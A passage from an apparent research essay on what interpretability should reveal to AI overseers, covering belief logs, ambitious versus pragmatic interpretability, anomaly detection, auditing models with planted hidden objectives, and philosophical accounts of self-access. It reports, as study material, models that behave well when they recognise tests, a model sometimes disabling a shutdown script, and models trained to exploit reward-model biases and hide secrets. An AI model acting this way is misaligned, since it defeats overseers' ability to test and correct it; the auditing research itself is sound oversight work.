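A different objection is that a list of attitudes leaves out too much of the mechanism. Two networks might both believe that a patient is allergic to penicillin, and both agree that she is allergic to penicillin or latex. One might store the two claims separately, while the other stores only the penicillin claim and infers the second when asked. A log that listed only their attitudes would be the same for both.

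A test then rules out the penicillin allergy. The first network drops $p$ but still stores "$p$ or $q$", so it concludes that the patient is allergic to latex. The second has lost its only ground for "$p$ or $q$", so it draws no conclusion about latex. An overseer who relied on the log would expect both networks to give a surgeon the same advice about gloves, but their advice would differ.

The log of reasons that Chalmers describes would help, because it would show that the second network's belief in "$p$ or $q$" depends on $p$. But the overseer would then be using a description of how the network reaches its beliefs as well as a list of them. Chalmers says that attitudes are useful for many purposes but that an account of the algorithm will often predict behaviour better.

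### Attitudes against the four tests

This standard covers more than one limited to latent knowledge, because it includes goals and intentions, but it still misses some faults. For example, a bank's model may tend to refuse loans to a certain group without believing that lenders often refuse them or having a goal of refusing them. The state that led OLMo to write its invented sarcoidosis patients as women may be a tendency of this kind.

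The length of the log depends on what counts as an attitude. If even a thermostat has attitudes, then a model that tracks an open bracket arguably believes that the bracket is open, and the log fills up with the details that made the causal-use standard unworkable. A stricter definition, such as one based on the philosopher Stephen Stich's distinction between beliefs and the lower-level states that feed into them, would exclude those details, but it might also exclude states that matter to the overseer.

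The standard is not yet definite, because its four conditions come in degrees and nobody has said how much of each is enough. Uniformity also depends on the available tools, so a model that fails it now could pass once someone builds a better probe. Two competent people could agree on all the measurements and still disagree about whether the model believes a claim or merely accepts it.

Researchers can check claims about particular beliefs where the facts are known, by testing all four conditions and varying the evidence and the stakes. Claims about goals are harder to check because researchers seldom know a model's true goals and so can't tell whether a method has found them. This makes a developer's claim that a model has no dangerous goal the hardest for an overseer to verify, even though it is the one an overseer most wants to verify.

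## The whole mechanism or a chosen set of states

A developer who says a model has no dangerous goal is making a claim about the whole model. The developer could support that claim by explaining everything the model computes, or by picking the states that matter for a particular decision, studying those well and leaving the rest unexplained. Barez and colleagues call the first approach ambitious interpretability and the second pragmatic interpretability.

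Their survey describes six research orientations, including these two. The other four concern how mechanisms develop during training, how to predict and prevent bad behaviour before training ends, how models can explain themselves, and how to automate the analysis. Work on these four can support either policy, but it doesn't determine how much of a model an overseer needs to understand.

### What counts as a complete account

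An explanation can give the same outputs as a model and still describe a different computation. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) therefore assess faithfulness layer by layer. Let $x_i$ be the model's activations at layer $i$, and $s_i$ the activations that the explanation predicts there. The explanation is faithful to the extent that $s_i$ matches $x_i$ at every layer, for inputs from some distribution $D$.

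The model's own code passes this test perfectly, because $s_i = x_i$ everywhere, but nobody learns anything from it. A useful account must also be short enough to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat an explanation as a compression that helps people understand and predict new cases. They argue that the whole project depends on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, their conjecture that when networks learn algorithms that generalise, humans can understand those algorithms. If the conjecture fails for some part of a model, any account of that part will be either inaccurate or too long to understand.

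Like the causal-use standard, the definition depends on the inputs in $D$. An account can match every layer on those inputs and still leave out what happens on other inputs.

In practice, researchers use easier tests. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) describes a test for features in which researchers replace a model's activations with the values that a written explanation predicts, then check whether the model still performs as well. Another test checks whether a circuit is both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Gao reports that every existing technique scores zero on the strongest tests of this kind, so researchers make progress on weaker ones.

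### The case for understanding everything

Gao compares interpretability to debugging. A programmer can look for a fault by printing a few values, but she learns little from each one, and together they may mislead her. When she stops the program in a debugger and inspects it, she often finds that she had been relying on assumptions she hadn't noticed. An overseer who decides in advance which states to read is like the programmer who prints a few values. If a model might be scheming, which means pretending to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, both its behaviour and the few states the overseer chose may fit several explanations equally well.

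Gao also argues that if nobody understands why a fix works, it may stop working without warning when models change, and expects many pragmatic methods to break eventually. One commenter on Gao's post adds a reason to expect this. If developers keep choosing models in which an internal warning sign is weak, they may end up with models that have the same fault but no longer show the sign. Someone who understood the mechanism could see why the sign had failed and correct the fault itself.

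Researchers have made progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained how a language model names the recipient when one person gives something to another. Their circuit contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels, and it left out the MLPs. Gao and colleagues now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check a circuit, they replace everything outside it with average values over the full range of training text.

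However, these simple circuits come from new models trained with sparse connections, so the work doesn't explain models that people already use. Gao hopes it could lead to an interpretable GPT-1, a model OpenAI released in 2018, but concedes that full understanding may be impossible. A hospital that has to decide about a current model must do so before researchers know whether full understanding is possible.

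### The case for starting from a task

A team at Google DeepMind gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers choose a goal that matters for safety and then find a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards the goal.

Their main example is the testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Researchers at Anthropic found and subtracted a direction in its activations that represented awareness of being evaluated, and the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had exposed one state and explained very little of the mechanism, but the result changed the assessment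 of the model. The 8 per cent is only a rough guide to the model's behaviour in use, because the method only partly suppressed the awareness and may have disturbed other things.

Nanda and colleagues also draw on their disappointing experience with sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 improving these autoencoders and judged their progress by how accurately a few features could rebuild the activations, but they couldn't tell from a lower error what the features were good for. They learned more by testing the features on tasks. For instance, they predicted that a probe built on a few features would work better on unfamiliar data, and for the most part it didn't. Nanda (2025) recalls in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple steering worked better than more complex methods in the Sonnet 4.5 case.

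Sparse autoencoders have helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as a model's representation of whether it knows facts about someone. Nanda and colleagues conclude that sparse autoencoders suit open-ended discovery, and that researchers who already know what they want to study should build a dataset for it. This weakens the case for relying only on a fixed list of states, because an overseer who reads only those states never searches for others.

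Barez and colleagues rate the pragmatic approach as quick to have an impact, easy to scale and moderately robust to a deceptive model. They rate the ambitious approach as slow and hard to scale but highly robust, though the robustness rating is for a complete account of a model, which no one has.

### Questions that behaviour can't settle

An overseer who takes the pragmatic side still needs a rule for choosing states. One rule is to look inside a model only for answers that its behaviour can't provide. If people can recognise a fault in the outputs and find inputs that produce it, they can usually collect examples and train the fault away. Internal methods are more valuable when the outputs are too complicated to judge, or when nobody can find inputs that reveal the fault.

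Suppose all the chest x-rays showing pneumonia in a training set come from one hospital and all the healthy ones from another. A classifier can get every case right by recognising the hospital. Collecting x-rays that show whether it recognises pneumonia or the hospital might require moving sick patients between hospitals. Samuel Marks and colleagues studied a similar problem in 2024, using short biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A classifier trained to recognise the profession learned to recognise gender. They identified the concepts the classifier relied on and removed the irrelevant ones. It then recognised professions accurately, although they had never used a biography of a male nurse.

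This rule keeps the report short, but its results depend on how hard someone has tried to settle the question from behaviour. Nanda and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of mathematics problems and warned it that it would shut down before finishing them. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions, and it always complied when the prompt said that shutdown took priority over everything else. Changing the prompt therefore helped show whether the model was trying to preserve itself, a question that might have seemed to require examining its internal states. A developer has to record which behavioural tests failed to settle the question before anyone looked inside the model, or the rule is not definite.

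### Errors that an expert can recognise

Interpretability could instead reveal whatever helps an expert in the subject notice a mistake. In the January 2026 research agenda *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez imagines a general practitioner who asks a model why it reached a diagnosis. The explanation is that the model linked the patient's tiredness to iron deficiency, which is common at her age. The doctor rejects the diagnosis because she knows the patient belongs to a small group in which the usual assumption fails. Barez would judge explanations by how many errors they help experts catch and how efficiently the experts decide. An explanation that persuades a doctor to trust a wrong answer counts as a failure.

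Another of his examples is less convincing. A patient has a cough and feels out of breath after a long flight, and the model suggests a lung infection. The explanation shows strong activity for infection and none for air travel or jet lag, and Barez treats jet lag as the more probable diagnosis. But jet lag doesn't make people breathless, and a doctor should also consider a blood clot in the lung, which long flights make more likely. The explanation would help the doctor if the mention of the flight made her think of a clot, but it would do harm if she replaced "infection" with "jet lag" and sent the patient home.

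Anyone who tests explanations this way should therefore also count the correct answers that experts reject. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong. Without explanations, doctors catch 4 of the errors and reject 5 correct answers, so they make 11 mistakes in total. With explanations, they catch 8 errors but reject 25 correct answers, so they make 27 mistakes. Catching the 4 extra errors might still be worth it if those were the dangerous ones.

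The rule works best where people already know what errors look like. Doctors have long experience with bad diagnoses, but no profession has comparable experience with models with hidden goals.

### Answers that arise for unusual reasons

The Alignment Research Center proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which would raise an alarm when a model's familiar behaviour arises for a new reason. This method does not require anyone to say what the model thinks.

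In the simplified SmartVault, the video shows a diamond ($v = 1$) if the diamond ($d = 1$) or the picture ($t = 1$) is there. The trusted cases have no picture, so the reason for $v = 1$ is always $d = 1$. A researcher can test whether this reason still holds by setting $d$ to 0 inside the predictor and recomputing $v$.

| Diamond ($d$) | Picture ($t$) | Expected video ($v$) | $v$ with $d$ set to 0 | Result |
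|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Usual reason |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Alarm |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Alarm |

The researcher catches the theft without a label for the picture or any knowledge that such tricks exist. The last row also produces an alarm even though the diamond is safe, but the owner would probably want to hear about the picture anyway. The example is easy because the researcher already knows which internal value is $d$. In a real network, she would need an explanation of the trusted cases that didn't depend on labels for internal values.

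Unusual reasons are also often harmless, as when a patient has a rare disease. If one answer in 10,000 arises for a bad reason, and the detector always catches it but also flags 1 per cent of the others, the overseer gets about 100 false alarms for each real one. The detector also can't find a fault already present in the trusted cases. OLMo usually invented a woman when it wrote about sarcoidosis, so the detector would never flag another invented woman.

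### Auditing a model with a planted objective

The best way to compare methods for finding a hidden goal is to plant one in a model and see which methods find it. Marks and colleagues did this in a 2025 auditing game, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing its objective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) built an open copy of that model for other researchers to use, and describe both models in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

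The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training in place of human judges. The model first learned from invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, including a supposed preference for answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate didn't belong and wrote numbers with needless decimals. An auditor who noticed these habits could take them for unrelated quirks, and would have to discover what connected them.

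Internal evidence could supply the connection, because the model represented the idea of reward-model biases while it showed the quirks, and this representation influenced what it wrote. But the teams could also learn much from text alone. Samples revealed something about the biases 1.2 per cent of the time when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 11.4 per cent of the time when it continued a passage that described the assistant in the third person. An auditor would therefore need about 83 samples on average to get one revealing text with the first technique and about 9 with the second, although she would still have to recognise it.

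The copy, based on Llama 3.3 70B, was trained to resist interrogation and revealed almost nothing in 100 samples with either technique. The difference from the original is real for third-person texts but may be due to chance for the user's next message, because a technique that works 1.2 per cent of the time will produce no revealing text in 100 samples about 30 per cent of the time.

Sheshadri and colleagues then summed the activity of each sparse-autoencoder feature at the token that introduces the assistant's reply and examined the 20 strongest. One was active when the model added decimals, recommended films or urged people to vote, and also when it read the invented documents. This feature looks like the common cause that an auditor would want to find, but its usual label wouldn't have suggested reward models, because in the original Llama it responds mainly to chemistry and other technical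 text, with some material on machine learning. The researchers knew what they had planted, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped someone who didn't.

### Audits of 56 models

Comparing methods on only one planted objective is a narrow test. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to play a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and half from documents reporting that the assistant behaved that way. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a stricter method.

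The auditor was another AI, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always converse with the model, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. The average success rates included the following:

| What the auditor had besides ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Continuations of plain text, from many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
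| The user's next message, from many such prompts | 53.2% |
| Replies whose opening words the helper had chosen | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only text. Without the helper's varied prompts, the same three techniques did no better than conversation alone. Tools that read or change internal states raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made little difference on models that had learned from conversations, and they often made the auditor perform worse against the stricter training. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models.

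Part of the problem was how the auditor used its tools. Some produced accurate clues when the researchers tested them separately, but the auditor used them too little, failed to pick out the useful clues, or didn't turn a clue into a hypothesis. So even a well-chosen state may not help an overseer if it comes with a lot of other material. A more capable auditor than Haiku, a small model, might do better with the same evidence.

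These audits were also easier than real ones in some respects. The auditor knew that there was something to find, and it wasn't penalized for its nine other guesses. If an overseer received ten accusations against every model, most of them false, checking them would take a lot of work. Success on the models that learned from documents may also not carry over to goals that develop by themselves, since Julian Minder and colleagues had found that simple interpretability techniques can recover the training material of some models trained this way.

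### Dangers that nobody put on the list

The usual objection to a list of dangerous states is that it omits whatever the people who wrote it failed to imagine. The Petri result in AuditBench is a mild case of this. Petri starts from written scenarios, and most of its standard ones are opportunities for serious sabotage. With Petri's transcripts, the auditor recognised a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without them. But it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without them. The auditor could still converse with the models as before, so the transcripts seem to have distracted it from something it would otherwise have found.

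Developers can add a state to the list after an incident, an open-ended search with a sparse autoencoder, or a suspicious test result. For example, detecting Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being evaluated became urgent because a score of zero looked suspiciously good. But in each case the danger has to leave some trace before anyone looks for it, and a model that waits for a rare opportunity may leave none in its behaviour.

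One advantage of a list is that an overseer can check whether the developer kept to it. For example, a developer can agree to test for ten named states and publish the methods and error rates for each. The overseer can confirm that the developer did this, but not that the ten states were the right ones.

### What an unexplained remainder can contain

An account of the whole mechanism is supposed to remove the need for such foresight. In practice it will leave something out, and a high score doesn't show that the missing part is harmless. Suppose that a model gives each patient a risk score. The ordinary part of the score varies with a standard deviation of 1, and for one patient in 10,000, chosen independently of it, a hidden rule adds 5. The variance from the hidden rule is

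$$5^2 \times 0.0001 \times 0.9999 \approx 0.0025,$$

out of a total of 1.0025. An account that omitted the rule entirely could still explain 99.75 per cent of the variation. Current circuits leave a far larger share unexplained.

Another commenter on Gao's post goes further, arguing that to answer even one question about a model with certainty, a person would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in it could overturn the answer, and no person can take in that much detail. Researchers could settle for a good argument instead of a proof. But when they disable one part of a network, other parts may make up for it, and some components counteract the rest, so a convincing argument about one part can still be wrong about the whole. The commenter doubts that research that aims only for good arguments would differ much from pragmatic interpretability.

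A partial account still has one advantage over a list, because researchers can measure where it fails. The account of the risk score is almost perfect on average, but it is wrong by 5 standard deviations for the patient the hidden rule affects. A monitor that compared the account's prediction with the model's actual score for every patient would detect this error immediately, even if nobody knew about the rule. Developers who explain a mechanism should therefore report the explanation's largest errors along with the average, and keep checking for new ones while the model is in use. This check works only when the rule takes effect, so the rule may go undetected until it affects a patient.

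## What it means for a state to be accessible to the system

Under the last candidate standard, self-access, interpretability should reveal the states available to the model's own reasoning, control or report. This standard depends on how the model is organised, whereas anyone who lists dangerous states has to guess which ones will matter. The idea comes from the study of people, who have access to some of their mental states but not others. Drayson, in *The psychology of implicit knowledge*, gives speaking a language and riding a bicycle as standard examples of implicit knowledge, which people have but can't put into words.

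### Stich on beliefs and the states behind them

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, argued that psychologists were overlooking a difference between beliefs and many of the states that produce them. He used the term "subdoxastic" for states that help to cause a belief without being beliefs. For example, someone who has never studied grammar can look at a few sentences labelled "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" and then sort new ones consistently. She presumably relies on stored information about her language, but she can't say how she does it. Depth perception is similar. Béla Julesz showed each eye a copy of the same grid of random black and white dots, with one patch shifted sideways in one copy. People saw the patch in front of the rest or behind it. Their visual systems must have registered the shift, but people could report only that some dots looked nearer than others.

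Stich names two features that beliefs have and these states lack. One is access to consciousness. A cooperative adult who believes something will normally say so when asked, and will become aware of the belief when she turns her attention to it. People can't do this with the rules of their grammar, and Stich notes that writing a grammar would be much easier if they could. To allow for the unconscious beliefs described in psychoanalysis, he adds the condition that no psychological mechanism is blocking the usual route from belief to awareness.

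The other feature is inferential integration, which means that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose you believe that if a certain rule of grammar holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that he is mistaken, but you won't if the rule is only stored in the machinery that processes your speech. Inference from your beliefs doesn't produce such isolated states either. A trustworthy friend could convince you that a dot sits slightly to one side on your left retina, but nothing she said would produce the state with which your visual system registers this.

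An experiment by E. H. Hess shows why Stich wanted both features. Men looked at two almost identical photographs of a young woman and found one more attractive, without noticing that Hess had enlarged the pupils in it. Some might have noticed if he had asked about the pupils, so the information was not wholly inaccessible. Stich still doesn't want to call the original state a belief. Someone asked for her mother's maiden name recalls a belief she already had, whereas a question about the pupils more likely starts a process that forms a new one. Until he forms that belief, a man who noticed larger earlobes in the same photograph would not conclude that several facial features were larger.

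### Harman's view

Gilbert Harman argued in 1973 for a much wider notion of belief. A perceiver uses cues such as overlapping surfaces to work out how far away things are, and Harman thought it natural to call this inference. He traced the inference back to the stimulation of the retina. Since he held that people use these stimulations in inference as they use beliefs, he concluded that there is some reason to count the stimulations as beliefs.

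Stich agrees that inference may reach that far down, although he considers this a question for experiments. He rejects the assumption that only beliefs can take part in inference, and asks what a person with a certain retinal stimulation is supposed to believe. Harman admits that most people know nothing about their retinal nerves, and suggests that the content of the belief may be impossible to put into words. Stich takes this as a concession that such states differ from ordinary beliefs. If everyone adopted Harman's usage, psychologists would need a new word for the states that people can report and reason with freely.

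Stich seems to have the stronger argument, but it establishes only that the distinction is worth making. It doesn't explain why access and integration should occur together. Stich suspected that their occurring together was more than a coincidence, but he left the question open.

### Whether either feature draws a principled line

Later philosophers doubted that either feature could mark the boundary. Skidelsky (2007), in *La distinción doxástico-subdoxástico*, reviews Martin Davies's three objections to using conscious access as the criterion. People have unconscious beliefs. They can reason from "if $p$ then $q$" and "$p$" to "$q$" without being able to state the rule they are following. And a subdoxastic state might cause a conscious sensation, such as a twinge, without thereby becoming a candidate for belief. Skidelsky agrees with Davies that access doesn't separate beliefs from subdoxastic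 states in a principled way, but finds these reasons weak. The twinge, for instance, is an experience, and experiences can occur without leading to any belief.

Following Gareth Evans, Davies wanted to base the distinction on concepts. Someone who can think that the soup is hot and that the room is dark must also be able to think that the room is hot. States that process visual information need not combine this way, because the system that uses them may hold no information about the other objects or properties. Skidelsky argues that this criterion also fails to draw a principled line.

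Integration is also an imperfect test of belief. Mark Richard imagines someone who believes that there is trouble if Twain is asleep, and also believes that Clemens is asleep. If she doesn't know that Twain is Clemens, she won't conclude that there is trouble, although both states are plainly beliefs. Richard suggests that subdoxastic states may similarly fail to combine with beliefs because the mind represents their contents in different forms. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* adds that the states people express in words and those that show only in other behaviour both meet such criteria only partly.

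Declan Smithies thinks conscious access is enough for belief, even without integration. In a post also titled *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, he varies the Chomsky example. Suppose you are disposed to judge that $r$ is true, and you believe that if $r$ is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but you aren't disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. This seems irrational, so Smithies counts your representation of $r$ as a belief despite its isolation. If instead you are disposed to draw the conclusion but not to judge that $r$ is true, that also seems irrational, but in this case he says you don't believe $r$.

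Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, doubts that such cases settle the matter. One of Smithies's real examples is the Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes that an impostor has replaced his spouse but draws few conclusions from it. Malmgren replies that the delusion probably results from an impairment, and that a belief can be of a kind that normally combines with others even when something interferes with it. She also questions whether people would be irrational for failing to draw an inference that the normal layout of their minds made impossible.

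An overseer needs to know which feature a developer means by "accessible", because a state can have one of the two without the other. She doesn't have to decide which of these philosophers is right about belief. Smithies's version would be hard for her to apply because it concerns access to felt experience, and nobody knows whether language models have any.

### Access consciousness and felt experience

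Block (1995), in *On a confusion about a function of consciousness*, distinguishes access consciousness from phenomenal consciousness. He calls a state access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning and for the rational control of action and speech. These three conditions are together sufficient, but he doesn't require speech, because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, or what it is like to be in a state, such as having a pain. Block says he can't define it without circularity and can only point to it.

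Block illustrates experience without access with a person so absorbed in conversation that they realise only at noon that a pneumatic drill has been hammering outside the window for some time. He thinks the person experienced the noise all along but gained access to it at noon. He also thinks access without experience is conceivable, for instance in a robot that computes exactly what a person does but feels nothing, though he acknowledges that this is very controversial.

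Access in this sense depends on how a state's content functions within a system, so researchers can test a model for it without settling whether the model feels anything. Access can also change over time. Block compares it to his car, which is accessible to him now but won't be when his wife has it. Researchers who claim that a model has access to some fact therefore need to specify when, which in a transformer means at which layers and token positions.

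Stoljar, in *In Praise of Poise*, explains that "poised" has to mean more than "disposed". Someone who sees a comic book on the floor is disposed to reach for it if she wants it, but she isn't yet on the verge of doing so. If the disposition were enough, almost every belief and perception would be access-conscious. Tyler Burge objected that even being poised isn't enough to make a state conscious. While a man imagines a rainy night in Salisbury, his mind may be working on a philosophical problem. He could bring those thoughts to consciousness at any moment, but they are unconscious until he does.

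Block responded by requiring that a content be globally broadcast for free use. Stoljar thinks the problem remains. If "for free use" means only that other processes could use the content, the thoughts about philosophy may still qualify. If it means that some process must be using the content, they may also qualify, since unconscious work can produce a solution that suddenly comes to mind. Stoljar proposes that a state is access-conscious when it is poised for use because of attention to its content.

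"Accessible" is similarly ambiguous for language models. It might mean that a state could affect the output under some prompt, that it is ready to affect whatever the model does next, or that it is affecting the output now. The causal-use standard was also unclear about whether actual or possible inputs count, and calling a state "accessible" doesn't settle that.

### Global workspace theory and its five marks

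The idea of broadcasting comes from global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars set out in 1988. According to the theory, many specialised brain processes run in parallel and largely in isolation. A representation becomes consciously accessible when it enters a limited shared store, the workspace, from which many other processes can read it. Contents compete for entry, and attention influences which get in. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper on Anthropic's Claude models, uses the theory as a point of comparison.

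The theory suggests five marks of accessible content:

- **Report:** a person can put it into words on request.
- **Deliberate control:** she can call it to mind, hold it there and dismiss it.
- **Use in reasoning:** her effortful, step-by-step thinking works with it.
- **Flexible reuse:** whatever task she is doing can draw on it, and she can combine it with other accessible content in new ways.
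- **Selectivity:** only a small part of what her brain is processing has the other four marks at any moment.

Selectivity is a property of the whole collection of accessible states, so nobody can establish it by examining a single state. It is also the mark that could make self-access a practical standard, because an overseer would again have a report too long to read if most of a model's states were accessible.

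A workspace would help answer Stich's question, because if speech and reasoning both drew on one store, people could report roughly what they could reason with. But not all neuroscientists accept the theory, and a transformer lacks some of the structure that the theory ascribes to the brain. It has no obviously separate processors for different inputs, and no loops that send signals back to earlier layers within a single pass. The paper therefore claims only that some of the model's states play a similar functional role. A different mechanism could produce each of the five marks, so experiments are needed to show whether all five occur together in a model.

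### Blindsight

Brain damage can remove some of these marks and leave others. People with damage to the primary visual cortex often report seeing nothing in parts of their visual field. Yet some of them can reliably guess whether a line there is vertical or horizontal, or which way something is moving, and some can shape a hand correctly to grasp an object they say they can't see. In this condition, called blindsight, information about the object guides their actions even though they don't report seeing it.

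Block argues that blindsight patients lack access in his sense, because they don't use the information unless an experimenter offers them a choice. Anthony Marcel had observed that a thirsty patient wouldn't reach for a glass of water in the blind area. Block points out that this example isn't entirely realistic, since such patients probably can't make out the shape of a glass. A patient who hears himself guess "vertical" can reason from that guess, but his premise then comes from his own answer and not directly from the visual state.

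Block sketches an explanation based on a model by Daniel Schacter. In this account, a specialised visual process connects directly to the system that produces responses, but the damage has cut its route to the system in charge of reasoning. The patients who guess best tend to be those researchers judge most passive, perhaps because deliberate strategies get in the way. Similarly, one patient with alexia, who could no longer read words at a glance, became worse at guessing the meanings of unread words as their explicit reading improved. Block describes these explanations as highly speculative.

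He could have defined access so that the guesses people make in blindsight counted. He says access comes in degrees and kinds, and there is no right or wrong in where he draws the line. Where to draw it matters more to an overseer. Suppose that a medical model recommends a weaker painkiller when the notes suggest that a patient is black but, when a doctor asks, denies having considered race. The state that carries the patient's race resembles the visual information in blindsight. A standard that requires the model to be able to report a state would leave this one out, although it may be the state the hospital most needs to know about.

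### Four senses of self-access in a model

"Accessible to the model" can mean at least four things:

1. Some later layer reads the state, so that later computation depends on it.
2. Many different computations can use it.
3. The model can hold it or dismiss it on request.
4. The model can report it.

Being read by a later layer is the least demanding, and the other three presuppose it. Otherwise they can come apart. Here are four states that an imaginary hospital model might have:

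| State | Read by a later layer | Open to many computations | Held or dismissed on request | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The subject of the sentence is plural, which affects only the verb's ending | yes | no | no | no |
| The patient may have preeclampsia, which the developer trained the model never to mention | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The previous patient was allergic to latex, which the model keeps using after an instruction to ignore it | yes | yes | no | yes |
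| A confidence score that affects only the answer to "How sure are you?" | yes | no | no | yes |

The first state is like Stich's rules of grammar. The confidence score is more surprising, because the model can report it accurately and still give reckless advice when the score is low. An overseer who saw the model report low confidence might wrongly assume that this had made its advice more cautious.

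Experiments on real models show comparable gaps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes giving a model the same passage after different questions. When asked to continue a passage about the past, the model chose a word that fitted the tense, so some later computation depended on the tense. But the word "past" didn't appear in the readout of the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words an internal state disposes the model to say. It did appear when the model was asked when the events took place.

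This resembles Hess's photographs. The question seems to have put information the model was already using into a form it could name, so whether the model "can report" the tense depends on whether we mean before or after someone asks. This matters to an overseer because a tool that lists only what the model is ready to report on an ordinary run could miss information the model would readily name if asked.

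The researchers also told models to ignore a concept while copying an unrelated sentence. The concept appeared in the readout less often than when the models were told to think about it, but more often than when they were given no instruction. People have the same trouble when told not to think of a white bear. The models could hold a concept on request but couldn't completely dismiss it, so even the third sense covers two abilities that need separate tests.

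When researchers divided the representation of a concept into two parts, a small part largely determined what the model reported, and the much larger remainder had very little effect. So a model that can report preeclampsia may also have states that carry information about preeclampsia but that it can't report.

The preeclampsia row in the table also has a real counterpart in the Taboo models that Cywiński and colleagues trained, which used a secret word to compose hints but would not output the word itself. Under Stich's condition about blocking, a state that training has blocked the model from reporting still counts as one it would otherwise report. Without such a condition, a developer could shorten the report to the overseer by training the model not to mention race.

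### Access that comes only after training

Block imagines a patient with "superblindsight" who has learned to prompt himself. The thought that there is a horizontal line in his blind area comes to him as the solution to a problem might. Block says that this patient's visual state is access-conscious even though there is nothing it is like to have it. No such patient seems to exist. Smithies describes another way someone with blindsight could learn about the blind area. The patient notices that he is inclined to guess "X", knows that his guesses are usually right, and concludes that there is probably an X. His knowledge rests on observing his own inclinations, and Smithies denies that the unconscious perception provides any of the evidence.

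Training a model to report a state might teach it to base its answer on the state itself, or it might teach it to infer the state from the text it has already written, as an outside reader could. To tell these apart, a researcher can keep the text fixed and change the state. If the answer changes with the state, it doesn't depend on the text alone.

Even a direct route doesn't show what the model had access to before the training. With a little training, the two-bit system that outputs only $a$ could learn to output $b$ on request, because a linear probe can already read $b$. If access gained through further training counted as self-access, the system would have had self-access to $b$ from the start, and to almost anything else a probe can decode.

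It is therefore better to judge access in the model that the developer releases. It doesn't matter whether an ability to report arose early or late in that model's training, but further training produces a new model that needs a new assessment. Examples in a prompt are a harder case, because they can teach a model a new way of answering without changing its parameters. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used such examples to test whether models could monitor their own states. If the models had done well, it would have been unclear whether the examples had revealed existing access or created it.

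## The Jacobian lens and the states a model is ready to put into words

To test a language model for self-access, researchers have to choose candidate states and check whether they have the five marks of accessible content. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published the most extensive attempt in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for states that make a model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later in the text, and then tested whether the model also controls those states on request, reasons with them and reuses them across tasks. Most experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the team repeated the main ones on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and on Opus 4.5.

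### How the lens works

Suppose we add a small vector $\delta$ to the residual stream $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final residual stream, both at the same position and at later ones, because attention carries information forward. If $\delta$ is small enough, the effect at position $t'$ is roughly linear:

$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta.$$

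The fraction is a Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes. The model multiplies its final vector by a fixed matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token. Multiplying the Jacobian by $W_U$ therefore shows how $\delta$ raises or lowers each token's score.

These effects differ from one prompt to another, so Gurnee and colleagues average them:

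$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The average covers every starting position, every position from there onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, drawn from text like the model's training data. It gives one square matrix per layer. (In practice the default lens for Sonnet 4.5 stops one layer short of the end, because the last layer added noise.) To read a state, the researchers put this matrix in place of all the layers that follow:

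$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Here "norm" is the model's usual rescaling and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. These probabilities rank every token in the vocabulary, and the researchers read the top of the list. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the formula gives the logit lens, which assumes that a middle layer uses the same coordinates as the last one.

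An invented example shows why the averaging matters. Suppose a direction in a middle layer stands for spiders. We push the state a little way along it in three prompts and record how the scores of two words change:

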